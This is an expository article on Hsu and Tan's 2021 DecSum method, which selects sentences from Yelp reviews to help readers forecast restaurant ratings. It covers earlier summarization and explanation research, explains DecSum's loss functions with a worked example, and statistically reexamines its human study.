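# Decision-focused summarization: Hsu and Tan's 2021 method, its tests and later work

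## Summaries, explanations and human decisions before 2021

Decision-focused summarization is the task of choosing part of a text so that a reader can make a specific decision well. Chao-Chun Hsu and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago proposed it in *Decision-Focused Summarization* (2021). Their algorithm, DecSum, picks sentences from a restaurant's first ten Yelp reviews to help a reader forecast the restaurant's later rating, and people who read its selections forecast slightly better than chance. The idea draws on older research in automatic summarization and in explainable machine learning, which tries to show people what drives a model's predictions.

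Hsu and Tan give the example of a doctor who must judge a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer from a large stack of medical notes. A summary that covers the notes evenly should mention a knee injury they describe, even though it doesn't help the doctor judge that risk. Hsu and Tan make the same complaint about stock analysts' reports, whose disclaimers may be of little use to an investor. They attribute the problem to text-only summarization, which judges relevance from the text alone, with no knowledge of the decision.

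### What counts as relevant

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary is newly written. Extraction is simpler and cannot invent facts, but a copied sentence can lose its meaning without the text around it. In *Summarization*, Goldstein and Carbonell show an extract from a 3,772-sentence dissertation on computational geometry. One sentence in the extract refers to points by single letters that are defined only in the surrounding pages of the dissertation.

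Most extractive systems need some rule against repetition, since the sentences that best match a topic tend to resemble one another. The standard rule comes from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. MMR stands for maximal marginal relevance. The procedure builds a selection one item at a time, and at each step it takes the candidate with the highest value of

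$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(D_i, Q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{D_j \in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(D_i, D_j).$$

Here $Q$ is the user's query, $D_i$ is a candidate passage and $S$ is the set of passages already chosen. The first term measures how similar the candidate is to the query. The second subtracts its similarity to the chosen passage it most resembles. At $\lambda = 1$ the procedure ranks candidates only by relevance, and at $\lambda = 0$ only by how much they differ from the passages already chosen. Goldstein and Carbonell motivate the procedure with the example of a reporter who searches a news archive for air disasters and gets more than thirty articles in a row about the same crash.

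Including a query in the formula produces a query-focused summary. Goldstein and Carbonell also give the example of a physician who wants to know how a chemotherapy regimen affects elderly women, when the answer is on two pages of a 300-page clinical study and there is no sign of it in the abstract. If the user supplies no query, their system uses the average of the document's own word counts as the query. The resulting generic summary covers whatever the document is mostly about, which is why it includes the knee injury.

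A query is an easy fix for the doctor's problem for some questions, but it can miss relevant passages that share none of its words. The 1998 system scored passages by the words they shared with the query, giving rare words more weight, and dropped every passage below a threshold before applying the formula above. With the query "pancreas", a line recording that the patient has smoked for thirty years would score zero and be dropped. Hsu and Tan point out that a model trained to predict pancreatic cancer may learn that smoking is related to it, so that a summary built with the model's help would include the smoking history.

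The example is hypothetical (the paper's experiments use restaurants), and a doctor would know to search for smoking as well. The problem is more serious for predictors the doctor does not know about. A similarity measure that placed "tobacco" near "cancer" would reduce the problem but not solve it, because it would still be based on how people use words, not on which patients fell ill.

The term "decision summarization" already referred to a different task. In *Summarizing Decisions in Spoken Meetings*, Wang and Cardie (2011) worked with transcripts of design meetings and tried to produce one short statement for each decision the team had reached, for instance that a remote control would have a rubber case. Decision-focused summarization is instead meant to help someone, such as a doctor, make a decision that is still open.

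### How researchers judged summaries

The most convenient way to test a summary was to measure its overlap with a reference text. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) is a set of measures that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a machine's summary shares with "ideal" summaries written by people. In the simplest version, the score is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the machine's summary. Once people have written the references, scoring is automatic. Wang and Cardie, for example, used ROUGE to score their summaries of meeting decisions.

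The weak point of metrics such as ROUGE is the reference summary. Mani, House and colleagues warned before ROUGE existed, in *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (1999), that an ideal summary is hard to establish. They noted that many different abstracts can summarize one document, and that several earlier studies had found that people agree poorly on which sentences to extract.

A second approach asks readers which summary they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI and then trained on the answers. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and fitted a reward model, which assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to a summary $y$ of a post $x$. Training minimized

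$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that the preferred summary should end up with the higher number. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer toward high rewards. Readers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, managed 43%.

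In the same study, Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their imitation-trained models and found that readers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the preference-trained model, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Optimizing lightly against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, readers liked them less even as the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's rankings were roughly the reverse of readers' rankings. The same problem could affect any method that selects text to satisfy a trained model, including DecSum.

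Readers' preferences also depend on the criterion they apply, which in this case was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. A summary of medical notes that leaves out the knee injury could score lower on that criterion and still be better for the cancer decision.

The third approach gives people a task and measures how well they do it. In May 1998 the US government ran a large test of this kind on sixteen summarization systems, with 51 professional information analysts as subjects. In one task, an analyst saw a topic and a document and judged whether the document was relevant. Nobody told the analysts whether they had the full text or a summary. Mani and colleagues report that a judgment took 59 seconds on average with full texts and 33 seconds with summaries of unrestricted length. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell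 from 0.67 to 0.64, which was not statistically significant. Summaries capped at a tenth of the original length cut the time to 20 seconds, but accuracy fell to 0.53, mostly because analysts missed relevant documents when the summary omitted the relevant part.

McKeown, Passonneau and colleagues (2005), in *Do Summaries Help?*, moved the test closer to real work. They had 45 people compile reports on news topics, with half an hour per topic and about forty articles to draw on. Some participants got no summaries, while others got single sentences, summaries from a system called Newsblaster, or summaries by hired writers. Over all four topics, the differences in report quality were not significant. After the team dropped one topic that it considered badly designed, reports written with Newsblaster summaries scored 0.43, against 0.34 for reports written without any. This was the only significant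 difference between conditions, and because it appeared only after a quarter of the topics were removed, it is suggestive at best. The survey answers suggest that readers may not prefer the summaries that help them most. On average, participants were most satisfied with the human-written summaries, but on the three remaining topics those summaries led to slightly lower-scoring reports than Newsblaster's (0.40 against 0.43, not a significant difference).

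Tests like these are slow and expensive, and they became rare. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) described the earlier task-based studies of summarization as more than a decade old. Both tests were also scored against answers that other people could provide by reading, which matters for forecasting. In the 1998 test, earlier human assessors had decided which documents were relevant. In the news study, a report earned more credit for a fact the more often other participants had included it.

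### Attribution methods and the fake-review experiment

Meanwhile researchers in explainable machine learning were working on a neighbouring problem: which parts of an input matter to a model's output? An attribution method scores how much each part contributed. For a linear text classifier this is easy, because the output is a weighted sum over words,

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ counts occurrences of word $i$, and the learned weight $w_i$ gives the effect of each occurrence. More complex models need an approximation. A well-known method, LIME, fits a small linear model that mimics the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input and takes the weights from that.

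Much of this work aimed to help developers understand and debug their models. A more ambitious hope was that explanations would help people make better decisions. If a model has learned a real pattern that people miss, highlighting the words behind its prediction might show them the pattern, and they could decide better without simply following the model's prediction.

Lai and Tan tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The reviews came from an existing dataset of 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones, written by online workers who were paid to describe an imagined stay. A linear classifier trained on four fifths of the reviews correctly classified 87% of the remaining 320. Lai and Tan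 then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 80 for each version of the interface. Each worker saw three practice reviews, then judged 20 of the test reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Each test review got five judgments per version. The heatmap in the table below shades the ten most heavily weighted words in a review. It does not show whether they suggest a genuine or a fake review, so it does not reveal the model's answer. The figure for the heatmap shown alone comes from a later slide deck, Tan's *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*.

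| What the participant saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| Review with heatmap | 57.6% |
| Review with the model's predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The model alone | 87% |

Without help, people did no better than chance at spotting fake reviews. Highlighting helped a little, but Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the practice reviews. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in the fake practice review and then looked for them in other reviews. People improved more when they could see the model's answer, but no version of the interface made them as accurate as the model.

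The heatmaps seem to have helped mostly by making the model's label more persuasive, though participants took some information from the real highlights. Adding a heatmap to the label raised accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%, nearly as much as stating the model's accuracy did. Participants who saw the label and heatmap followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. If they had followed it that often without regard to whether it was right, their expected accuracy would have been 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71%, close to the 72.5% they reached. Heatmaps that shaded random words also made people follow the model more often than the label alone did, though less often than the real ones (73.4% against 78.7%). A false statement that the model was only 50% accurate also made people follow it more often than the label alone did.

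Part of the difficulty is that people may not understand an attribution even when it is correct. The word "Chicago", for example, counted as evidence that a hotel review was fake. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) explain that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while a real guest would name specific places. Readers can't learn this from a red highlight, so Lai, Liu and Tan tried teaching people the patterns beforehand, through written guidelines or worked examples. Participants then reached about 60% accuracy with no further help and above 70% with help during the task. The higher figure was not a significant improvement on the best result of the earlier study.

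### Emulation and discovery

Lai and colleagues explained these modest results by distinguishing emulation tasks from discovery tasks, a distinction Tan used repeatedly. In an emulation task, such as recognizing objects in photographs or deciding whether a review sounds angry, people supply the right labels and the model learns to imitate them. In a discovery task, the label comes from something other than human judgment, such as whether a defendant released on bail goes on to commit a crime, how widely a message spreads, or whether a reviewer ever stayed at the hotel. In forecasting, the label comes from a later event. A model can find patterns in such data that people have never noticed, and a person's opinion about the answer is only a guess. Emulation and discovery are ends of a continuum, since a novice may still learn something from a model that imitates experts.

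Many datasets treated explanations written by people as a gold standard. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that people who can predict an outcome can't necessarily explain it. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say in detail why. People also report their own reasoning inaccurately and readily explain wrong answers. These problems arise even when people know the right label, which they often don't in discovery tasks.

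To score a forecasting summary with ROUGE, somebody must first write an ideal summary, which requires knowing which sentences in ten reviews predict a restaurant's rating forty reviews later. If people cannot make that forecast, their choice of sentences reflects what they believe to be predictive, and a high ROUGE score means only that the machine has reproduced that belief. Hsu and Tan give two reasons to doubt such references: people's limited accuracy and the volume of text a writer would have to digest. Telling the writer the outcome in advance would not help much, because an explanation that fits a known outcome is easy to produce and may have nothing to do with what could have predicted it. Reader preference has a similar problem, since a judge who cannot forecast has no good way of telling which of two summaries would lead to the better forecast. Human-written summaries could still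 compete in a task-based test, as they did in the news study, but they cannot serve as the standard for scoring other summaries.

Tan's interest in this subject began with people more than with summaries. While at the University of Colorado Boulder, he won a National Science Foundation award to study how humans give and interpret explanations, which he said in CU Boulder's *Bridging the gap between AI and humans* most computational research neglected. He came to the view, set out in later slides, that explanations for discovery tasks should be judged by whether they help somebody decide. By that test the record was poor, since people working with a model rarely outperformed the model alone. He presented decision-focused summarization as one attempt to do better. Forecasting has the advantage that nobody has to write the correct answers. Yelp records the rating each restaurant later received,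 and those records can be used both to check a reader's forecast and to train a model to make one.

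## How DecSum chooses sentences

DecSum uses a model trained on past restaurants as a stand-in for the reader. It looks for a few sentences that lead the model to nearly the same forecast as all ten reviews. It also tries to match the reviews' mix of favourable and unfavourable sentences and to avoid repetition.

### The problem and the Yelp task

Hsu and Tan define the general problem without mentioning a model. A text is a set of sentences $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_S\}$, and $y$ is the decision somebody has to make. The task is to select a subset $\tilde X\subset X$ that supports making $y$. Unlike text-only summarization, the problem comes with a training set of past cases,

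$$D_{\text{train}}=\{(X_i,y_i)\},$$

each of which pairs a text with its outcome. In the cancer example, a case would be one patient's notes together with whether that patient later developed the disease.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as support, so DecSum trains a predictive model $f$ on the past cases and chooses sentences by their effect on the model's forecasts. Hsu and Tan describe $f$ as a "virtual decision maker". The method doesn't measure how people read the sentences, so any help it gives them depends largely on whether they draw conclusions similar to the model's forecasts.

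In the Yelp version, $X$ is the text of a restaurant's first 10 reviews and $y$ is its average star rating over the first 50. Those 50 include the 10 reviews in $X$, so the ratings from those 10 carry a fifth of the weight in $y$. If the first 10 ratings average 3 stars and the next 40 average 4, the target is $0.2\times 3+0.8\times 4=3.8$.

Hsu and Tan based the task on that of an investor who reads analysts' reports and has to judge whether a stock will rise. They chose restaurants because Yelp's data are public and because ordinary people may have sound intuitions about restaurants, so they could recruit participants. The forecast is a "decision" only in a loose sense, since the reader doesn't choose between actions. They used 64% of the 18,112 restaurants in the data to train the predictive model, 16% to choose its settings and 20% (3,623) to test the summaries.

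### The predictive model

Ten reviews contain 1,621 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, more than many language models of the time could accept. These models compare every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work, and models like BERT typically accepted at most 512 tokens. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) reduced the work by comparing most tokens only with their neighbours inside a fixed window. For a text of $n$ tokens and a window of $w$, the work grows with $n\times w$ instead of $n^2$. Information can still travel beyond one window because each layer of the network passes it along and a few chosen tokens are compared with the whole text. The pretrained Longformer accepts 4,096 tokens.

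Hsu and Tan fine-tuned a Longformer with 102 million parameters to forecast Yelp ratings. They made three passes over the training restaurants, each taking about an hour, with inputs of up to 3,000 tokens.

DecSum also needs forecasts from very short inputs, because it scores every sentence separately. The model was trained only on sets of ten reviews, so a single sentence is unlike its training data. Hsu and Tan tried two simpler models, logistic regression and a deep averaging network, but neither worked well on single sentences. A deep averaging network averages the vectors of a text's words and ignores their order. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) had presented it in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* as a fast alternative to more elaborate networks. On single sentences, logistic regression sometimes forecast more than 5 stars, and the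 averaging network sometimes more than 15.

Both also produced sentence scores with a roughly bell-shaped distribution in any group of similarly rated restaurants, with little sign of separate clusters for praise and complaint. Longformer's scores did separate positive, neutral and negative sentences, and the balance shifted as expected between low-rated and high-rated restaurants. This comparison checks plausibility, since a lone sentence has no true future rating. It also favours a model whose sentence scores track sentiment. That preference is reasonable for restaurant reviews, but the check would not show whether a model had learned a predictor that readers overlook, like the smoking history in the cancer example.

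### Three losses

DecSum compares candidate summaries by a loss, a number it tries to make as small as possible. The loss has three parts.

Decision faithfulness means that the summary leads to about the same forecast as the full text:

$$\mathcal L_F=\log\big|f(\tilde X)-f(X)\big|.$$

To get $f(\tilde X)$, the algorithm joins the chosen sentences in the order in which they appeared in the reviews and runs the model on the combined text. The result may differ from the average of the sentences' individual scores. For example, the model might score two sentences at 2 and 5 stars separately but forecast 3.1 stars for them together. The formula compares this forecast with the model's forecast from the original reviews, not with the restaurant's later rating, which is unknown when the summary is needed. A faithful summary therefore reproduces any error in the model's original forecast.

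Faithfulness alone would allow a misleading summary. If half the reviewers loved a restaurant and half hated it, the model might forecast 3 stars, and so might one lukewarm sentence about the parking. Decision representativeness guards against this. The algorithm runs the model on each sentence separately and compares the forecasts from the chosen sentences, $\hat Y_{\tilde X}$, with the forecasts from all the sentences, $\hat Y_X$:

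$$\mathcal L_R=\log W(\hat Y_{\tilde X},\hat Y_X).$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It treats each list of forecasts as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. As the documentation for SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a function in a widely used scientific software library, explains, the cost is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. For chosen sentences with forecasts $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and a full text with forecasts $b_1,\dots,b_S$,

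$$W=\min_T\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{S}T_{ij}\,|a_i-b_j|.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of weight that moves between $a_i$ and $b_j$. Each chosen sentence has a total weight of $1/K$, and each sentence of the full text has $1/S$. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, give the general definition, which works for lists of different lengths. DecSum needs the general form because a summary has far fewer sentences than its source.

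Textual non-redundancy depends on the wording alone and makes no use of the predictive model:

$$\mathcal L_D=\sum_{x\in\tilde X}\;\max_{x'\in\tilde X-\{x\}}\cos\big(s(x),s(x')\big).$$

The function $s$ uses a network called Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence into a vector, with similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The formula sums each chosen sentence's highest similarity to any other chosen sentence. This penalty resembles the one in maximal marginal relevance, but it can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

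The total is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\mathcal L_F+\beta\mathcal L_R+\gamma\mathcal L_D,$$

and the standard version of DecSum sets all three weights to 1.

The logarithms affect the balance between the terms. Shrinking the gap between the two forecasts from 1 star to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 2.3, and so does shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01. Shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore lowers the loss by about 4.6, while replacing one of two identical sentences with an unrelated one lowers it by only 2. With equal weights, the formula can favor a summary with obvious repetition because its forecast is closer by an amount too small to be useful to readers.

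### A worked example

Suppose a text has six sentences, and the model, reading each one on its own, scores them 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 stars. Two possible summaries are the pair scored {5, 5} and the pair scored {2, 5}.

Each of the six sentences has a weight of one sixth, and each sentence in a pair has a weight of one half, so each chosen sentence must be matched with three of the six. The total distance between matched scores is smallest when the three lowest scores are matched with the lower chosen score and the three highest with the higher one.

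| Score in the full text | Match in {5, 5} | Distance | Match in {2, 5} | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **1.5** | | **0.67** |

One of the sentences scored 4 is matched to the 2, although 4 is closer to 5, because the 5 already has its full share of three sentences. Of all possible pairs, {2, 5} is the closest to the full text.

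Suppose also that the model forecasts 3.4 stars from the full text, 3.1 from the {2, 5} pair joined together and 4.9 from the {5, 5} pair. The cosine similarity between the two sentences is 0.2 in the {2, 5} pair and 0.7 in the {5, 5} pair, and it counts twice, once for each sentence. With natural logarithms, the total loss is $\log 0.3+\log 0.67+0.4\approx -1.2$ for the {2, 5} pair and $\log 1.5+\log 1.5+1.4\approx 2.2$ for the {5, 5} pair. DecSum selects the {2, 5} pair because its loss is lower.

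### The search and its cost

A text of 100 sentences has about $2.5\times 10^{17}$ possible 15-sentence summaries, too many to try them all, so DecSum builds the summary greedily. At each step it adds the sentence that gives the lowest total loss when combined with those already chosen, and it never removes a sentence.

DecSum chooses the first sentence by representativeness alone. Hsu and Tan did this to keep the search from stalling at the sentence that best matches the full-text forecast. Because the loss uses a logarithm, a sentence that matches the forecast almost exactly has an extremely low loss, and nearly any addition would raise it. Redundancy doesn't apply yet, because there is only one sentence. For a single sentence, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance from its score to the scores of all the others, which is smallest at the median. The search therefore begins with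 a sentence of middling opinion for that restaurant. In the invented example, this is a sentence scored 4, at a distance of 1.17.

A greedy search can miss a better summary because it keeps only one option at each step. In the example, if representativeness is the only criterion, a search that has chosen a sentence scored 4 next adds the 2, which gives a distance of 0.83, and can no longer reach the better pair {2, 5}. Hsu and Tan reduce this problem with a beam search, which keeps the four best partial summaries at each step. Here, the first step keeps both sentences scored 4 and both scored 5, so the search can find {2, 5} at the second step by adding the 2 to a 5.

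Hsu and Tan ran the search until it had selected 15 sentences per restaurant, which let them study the effect of summary length. For their main tests, they took sentences in the order of selection and stopped once the total passed 50 tokens, about 3% of the average input. They chose this limit to match the average output of BART, an abstractive system in their comparison whose output length is hard to control. In their examples, 50 tokens covers two to five sentences. The selection for a Jimmy John's sandwich shop in Scottsdale, Arizona, includes "Freaky fast!" and a complaint about "kids" who laughed at a man behind his back. Because these summaries are the first sentences of a longer selection, the search does not guarantee that each is the best summary of its length.

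Selecting 15 sentences for each of the 3,623 test restaurants took three days, or a little over a minute per restaurant. Without the faithfulness term, the whole test set took less than an hour. The algorithm can compute the single-sentence forecasts once and reuse them, but the faithfulness term requires a new model call for every combination of sentences it considers. With 100 sentences and four partial summaries, one step would need almost 400 calls. According to the notes with Hsu and Tan's code, the 50-token version takes about ten hours on a newer graphics card.

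### Two meanings of faithfulness

"Faithfulness" was already an established term in explainable machine learning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Hsu and Tan cite that work but say their concern is different. They want sentences that lead to the right forecast, whether or not the model relied on them when given the full text.

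Their loss is closest to a measure called sufficiency, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed for testing the passages a system offers as grounds for its prediction. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$ from the full text $x$, and $r$ is the extracted passage, then

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

A value near zero means the passage alone supports the prediction about as well as the full text. DeYoung and colleagues pair this with comprehensiveness, $m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$, which measures how far the probability falls when the passage is removed. DecSum has no equivalent. If all ten reviewers complain about slow service, one complaint may be enough for a good forecast, even though deleting it would leave the model's prediction almost unchanged. That small effect is a weakness if the sentence is supposed to explain the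 model, but a reader who wants to forecast the rating needs to see the complaint only once.

A summary can also match the forecast by coincidence. Among thousands of sentence combinations, some will lead the model to predict 3.4 stars for reasons unrelated to those behind its forecast from the full text. Even if readers made better decisions with the summary, the match could still be a coincidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached its answer.

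## What the 2021 experiments found for the model and for people

In Hsu and Tan's experiments, the predictive model forecast ratings about as well from DecSum's summaries of roughly 50 tokens as from all ten reviews. People who read the same summaries did only slightly better than chance.

### The competing methods

Hsu and Tan compared DecSum with five other methods, using summaries of similar length. One, called Random, picks sentences by chance. BART and PreSumm are text-only summarizers. BART writes an abstractive summary, while PreSumm copies sentences. Integrated Gradients and Attention are attribution methods that use the same predictive model as DecSum. Integrated Gradients estimates each token's contribution by tracking how the forecast changes as the input goes from a blank text to the real one. Attention uses the last layer's weights for each token. For both, Hsu and Tan added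 up the token scores in each sentence and took the sentences with the highest totals.

BART and PreSumm were fairly weak baselines. Hsu and Tan used versions trained to summarize news stories and did not retrain them on reviews. For one Las Vegas café, PreSumm picked the same sentence about a casino food court twice. The comparison also left out query-focused summarization, which Hsu and Tan describe as closely related to their problem.

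### Forecasts from the summaries

The first measure is the squared difference between the model's forecast from a summary and its forecast from all ten reviews, averaged over the test restaurants. The second compares the forecast from the summary with the restaurant's actual rating after 50 reviews. Lower is better for both.

| Text given to the model | Squared difference from full-text forecast | Squared error against actual rating |
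|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 0 | 0.135 |
| DecSum | 0.0005 | 0.136 |
| PreSumm | 0.339 | 0.478 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.475 |
| BART | 0.368 | 0.502 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.436 | 0.565 |
| Attention | 0.539 | 0.715 |

Taking the square roots of these figures converts them to stars. A forecast from a DecSum summary typically differs from the full-text forecast by about 0.02 stars, and one from a PreSumm summary by about 0.58 stars.

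DecSum's win is less impressive than it looks, because DecSum is the only method here that optimizes the quantity in the first column, and it does so using the same model that does the scoring. The 0.0005 mainly shows that the search works, and that ten reviews usually contain a few sentences that reproduce the model's forecast. The second column adds little for DecSum, since a summary that leads to the same forecast also leads to the same error. Scoring the summaries with a separately trained model would have been a harder test.

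More surprisingly, summaries from the attribution methods gave worse forecasts than random sentences did, even though these methods rely on the same model as DecSum. A sentence can contribute a lot to a forecast and still represent the reviews poorly. Summary length also matters. In a separate test, random sentences beat every competitor except Integrated Gradients once summaries passed 100 tokens.

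Hsu and Tan also ran DecSum with some of its three losses switched off.

| Losses in use | Squared difference from full-text forecast |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness and non-redundancy | 0.0002 |
| All three | 0.0005 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.0264 |
| Faithfulness and representativeness | 0.0378 |
| Representativeness and non-redundancy | 0.162 |
| Representativeness only | 0.175 |
| Non-redundancy only | 0.504 |

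Representativeness does not improve faithfulness. Removing the term reduces the difference from 0.0005 to 0.0002, though both values are too small to matter to a reader. The term is meant to preserve the mix of opinions, and it does make the Wasserstein distance to the full set of sentences significantly smaller, though this is again a quantity that DecSum optimizes. Selecting sentences for representativeness alone gives roughly half PreSumm's error, even though it does not try to match the forecast, and it avoids the slow part of the search.

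Adding non-redundancy to faithfulness cuts the difference from 0.0264 to 0.0002. Hsu and Tan take this as a sign that text-only criteria can support decisions, at least when a model makes them. However, at a given length, a perfect search for faithfulness alone would match the forecast at least as closely as any other version, so the improvement must come from how the greedy search proceeds or where the 50-token limit falls.

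### Sentiment and readability

Hsu and Tan checked the mix of opinions by running a separate sentiment classifier, trained on product reviews, over the chosen sentences. DecSum's selections covered positive, neutral and negative sentences more evenly than the other methods' selections did. PreSumm and BART tended towards positive sentences, and the attribution methods tended to skip neutral ones. This is better evidence than the Wasserstein distance because DecSum never uses the sentiment classifier.

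But DecSum's summaries are harder to read. Hsu and Tan scored them with SUM-QE, a model that rates summary quality. DecSum did worse than the competing methods on grammar, coherence, focus and how clear it is what words like "it" refer to. It scored highest on non-redundancy, but only slightly above BART (0.760 against 0.757). Some loss of coherence is probably unavoidable, because the method deliberately puts conflicting opinions from different reviewers next to each other.

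### The human study

Hsu and Tan thought it too hard for people to forecast a rating in stars, because few could tell a future 4.1 from a 4.2. So they asked people which of two restaurants would have the higher rating after 50 reviews. Both restaurants were in the same city and had the same average over their first ten reviews, but their averages after 50 reviews differed by at least one star. Because the first ten ratings make up a fifth of the final average, the averages of the next 40 had to differ by at least 1.25 stars.

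The test set contained 1,028 such pairs, from which Hsu and Tan drew 200 at random, with no more than 25 per city. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw an example pair, then judged ten pairs and spent at least 20 seconds on each. Three people judged every pair for each of four methods, so each method received 600 guesses from 60 people.

| Text provided | Model, all 1,028 pairs | Model, 200 study pairs | People, 200 study pairs |
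|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 76.0% | 85.5% | no test |
| DecSum | 76.1% | 85.5% | 54.7% |
| Random | 55.6% | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| PreSumm | 64.4% | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.3% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 200 study pairs were easier for the model than the full set, by more than a simple random draw would usually produce. The limit per city may partly explain this. The 76% on the full set is therefore a better guide to the model's accuracy on pairs of this kind, but the 85.5% on the study pairs is the right figure to compare with people, who judged those same pairs.

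Nobody in the main study read the full reviews, because participants in pilot studies found them overwhelming. The reviews for two restaurants total about 3,200 tokens, and each participant judged ten pairs. Hsu and Tan used random sentences as the comparison instead. The study therefore can't show whether a DecSum summary is better or worse than reading the full reviews, or how much accuracy people lose to save time.

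A pair of restaurants in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the method is meant to help. One was an IHOP, a pancake chain restaurant, and the other was Tasty Kabob, a Persian restaurant that ended up with the higher rating. PreSumm's summary of the IHOP contained only praise, for things such as cheesecake pancakes, football on television and "always delicious breakfast". Its summary of Tasty Kabob was mixed and included a sentence ranking it below a rival in Sacramento. Only one of three readers chose Tasty Kabob.

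DecSum also picked the sentences about the pancakes and the football, but between them it put a complaint about cold soup, forgotten drinks and a server who reheated the soup in a microwave. Its sentences about Tasty Kabob were mostly favourable, and all three readers chose Tasty Kabob. The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that it works, because three people guessing at random would all be right on about 25 of the 200 pairs.

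### Beating chance and beating random sentences

Hsu and Tan's main claim about people is that DecSum is the only method that enabled them to outperform chance. The p-value is 0.017, meaning that if people were only guessing, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 17 times in 1,000. The claim is correct as stated, but it does not show that DecSum helps people more than the other methods do.

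That would require comparing the methods with each other. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (2019), Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against inferring a difference because one result is significant and another is not. Two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A difference is also more uncertain than either result. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a statistics blog post, notes that the standard error of the difference between two identical experiments is $\sqrt2$ times that of each one.

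Hsu and Tan did not publish a direct comparison between DecSum and Random. The following calculation is not theirs, but it uses their percentages. If all the guesses are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.547\times0.453}{600}+\frac{0.507\times0.493}{600}}\approx0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. The observed gap is 4.0 points, about 1.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points in Random's favour to 10 points in DecSum's.

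By the same calculation, the p-value is about 0.08 against PreSumm and 0.04 against Integrated Gradients. Pooling the three competitors gives a gap of 4.9 points and a p-value of about 0.04. Nobody planned these comparisons in advance, and the result for Integrated Gradients would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The study doesn't establish that DecSum is better than picking sentences at random, though it may well be better than the alternatives.

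The guesses are also not really independent. Each person made ten of them, three people judged each pair with each method, and some restaurants appeared in several pairs. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend treating the person, not the single observation, as the unit of analysis in such cases. If some people are consistently better at the task, the calculation understates the uncertainty. But every method was tested on the same 200 pairs, which could make the comparison more precise. The individual guesses would show which effect is larger, but Hsu and Tan's notes on their published code do not mention them.

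Hsu and Tan's study was not small for its field, but they would have needed about 2,450 guesses per method, four times as many as they collected, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point advantage over Random. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments from a 2019 conference in which people rated text, and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer, usually with three ratings each. It concluded that many such studies were too small to detect modest improvements, and that significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

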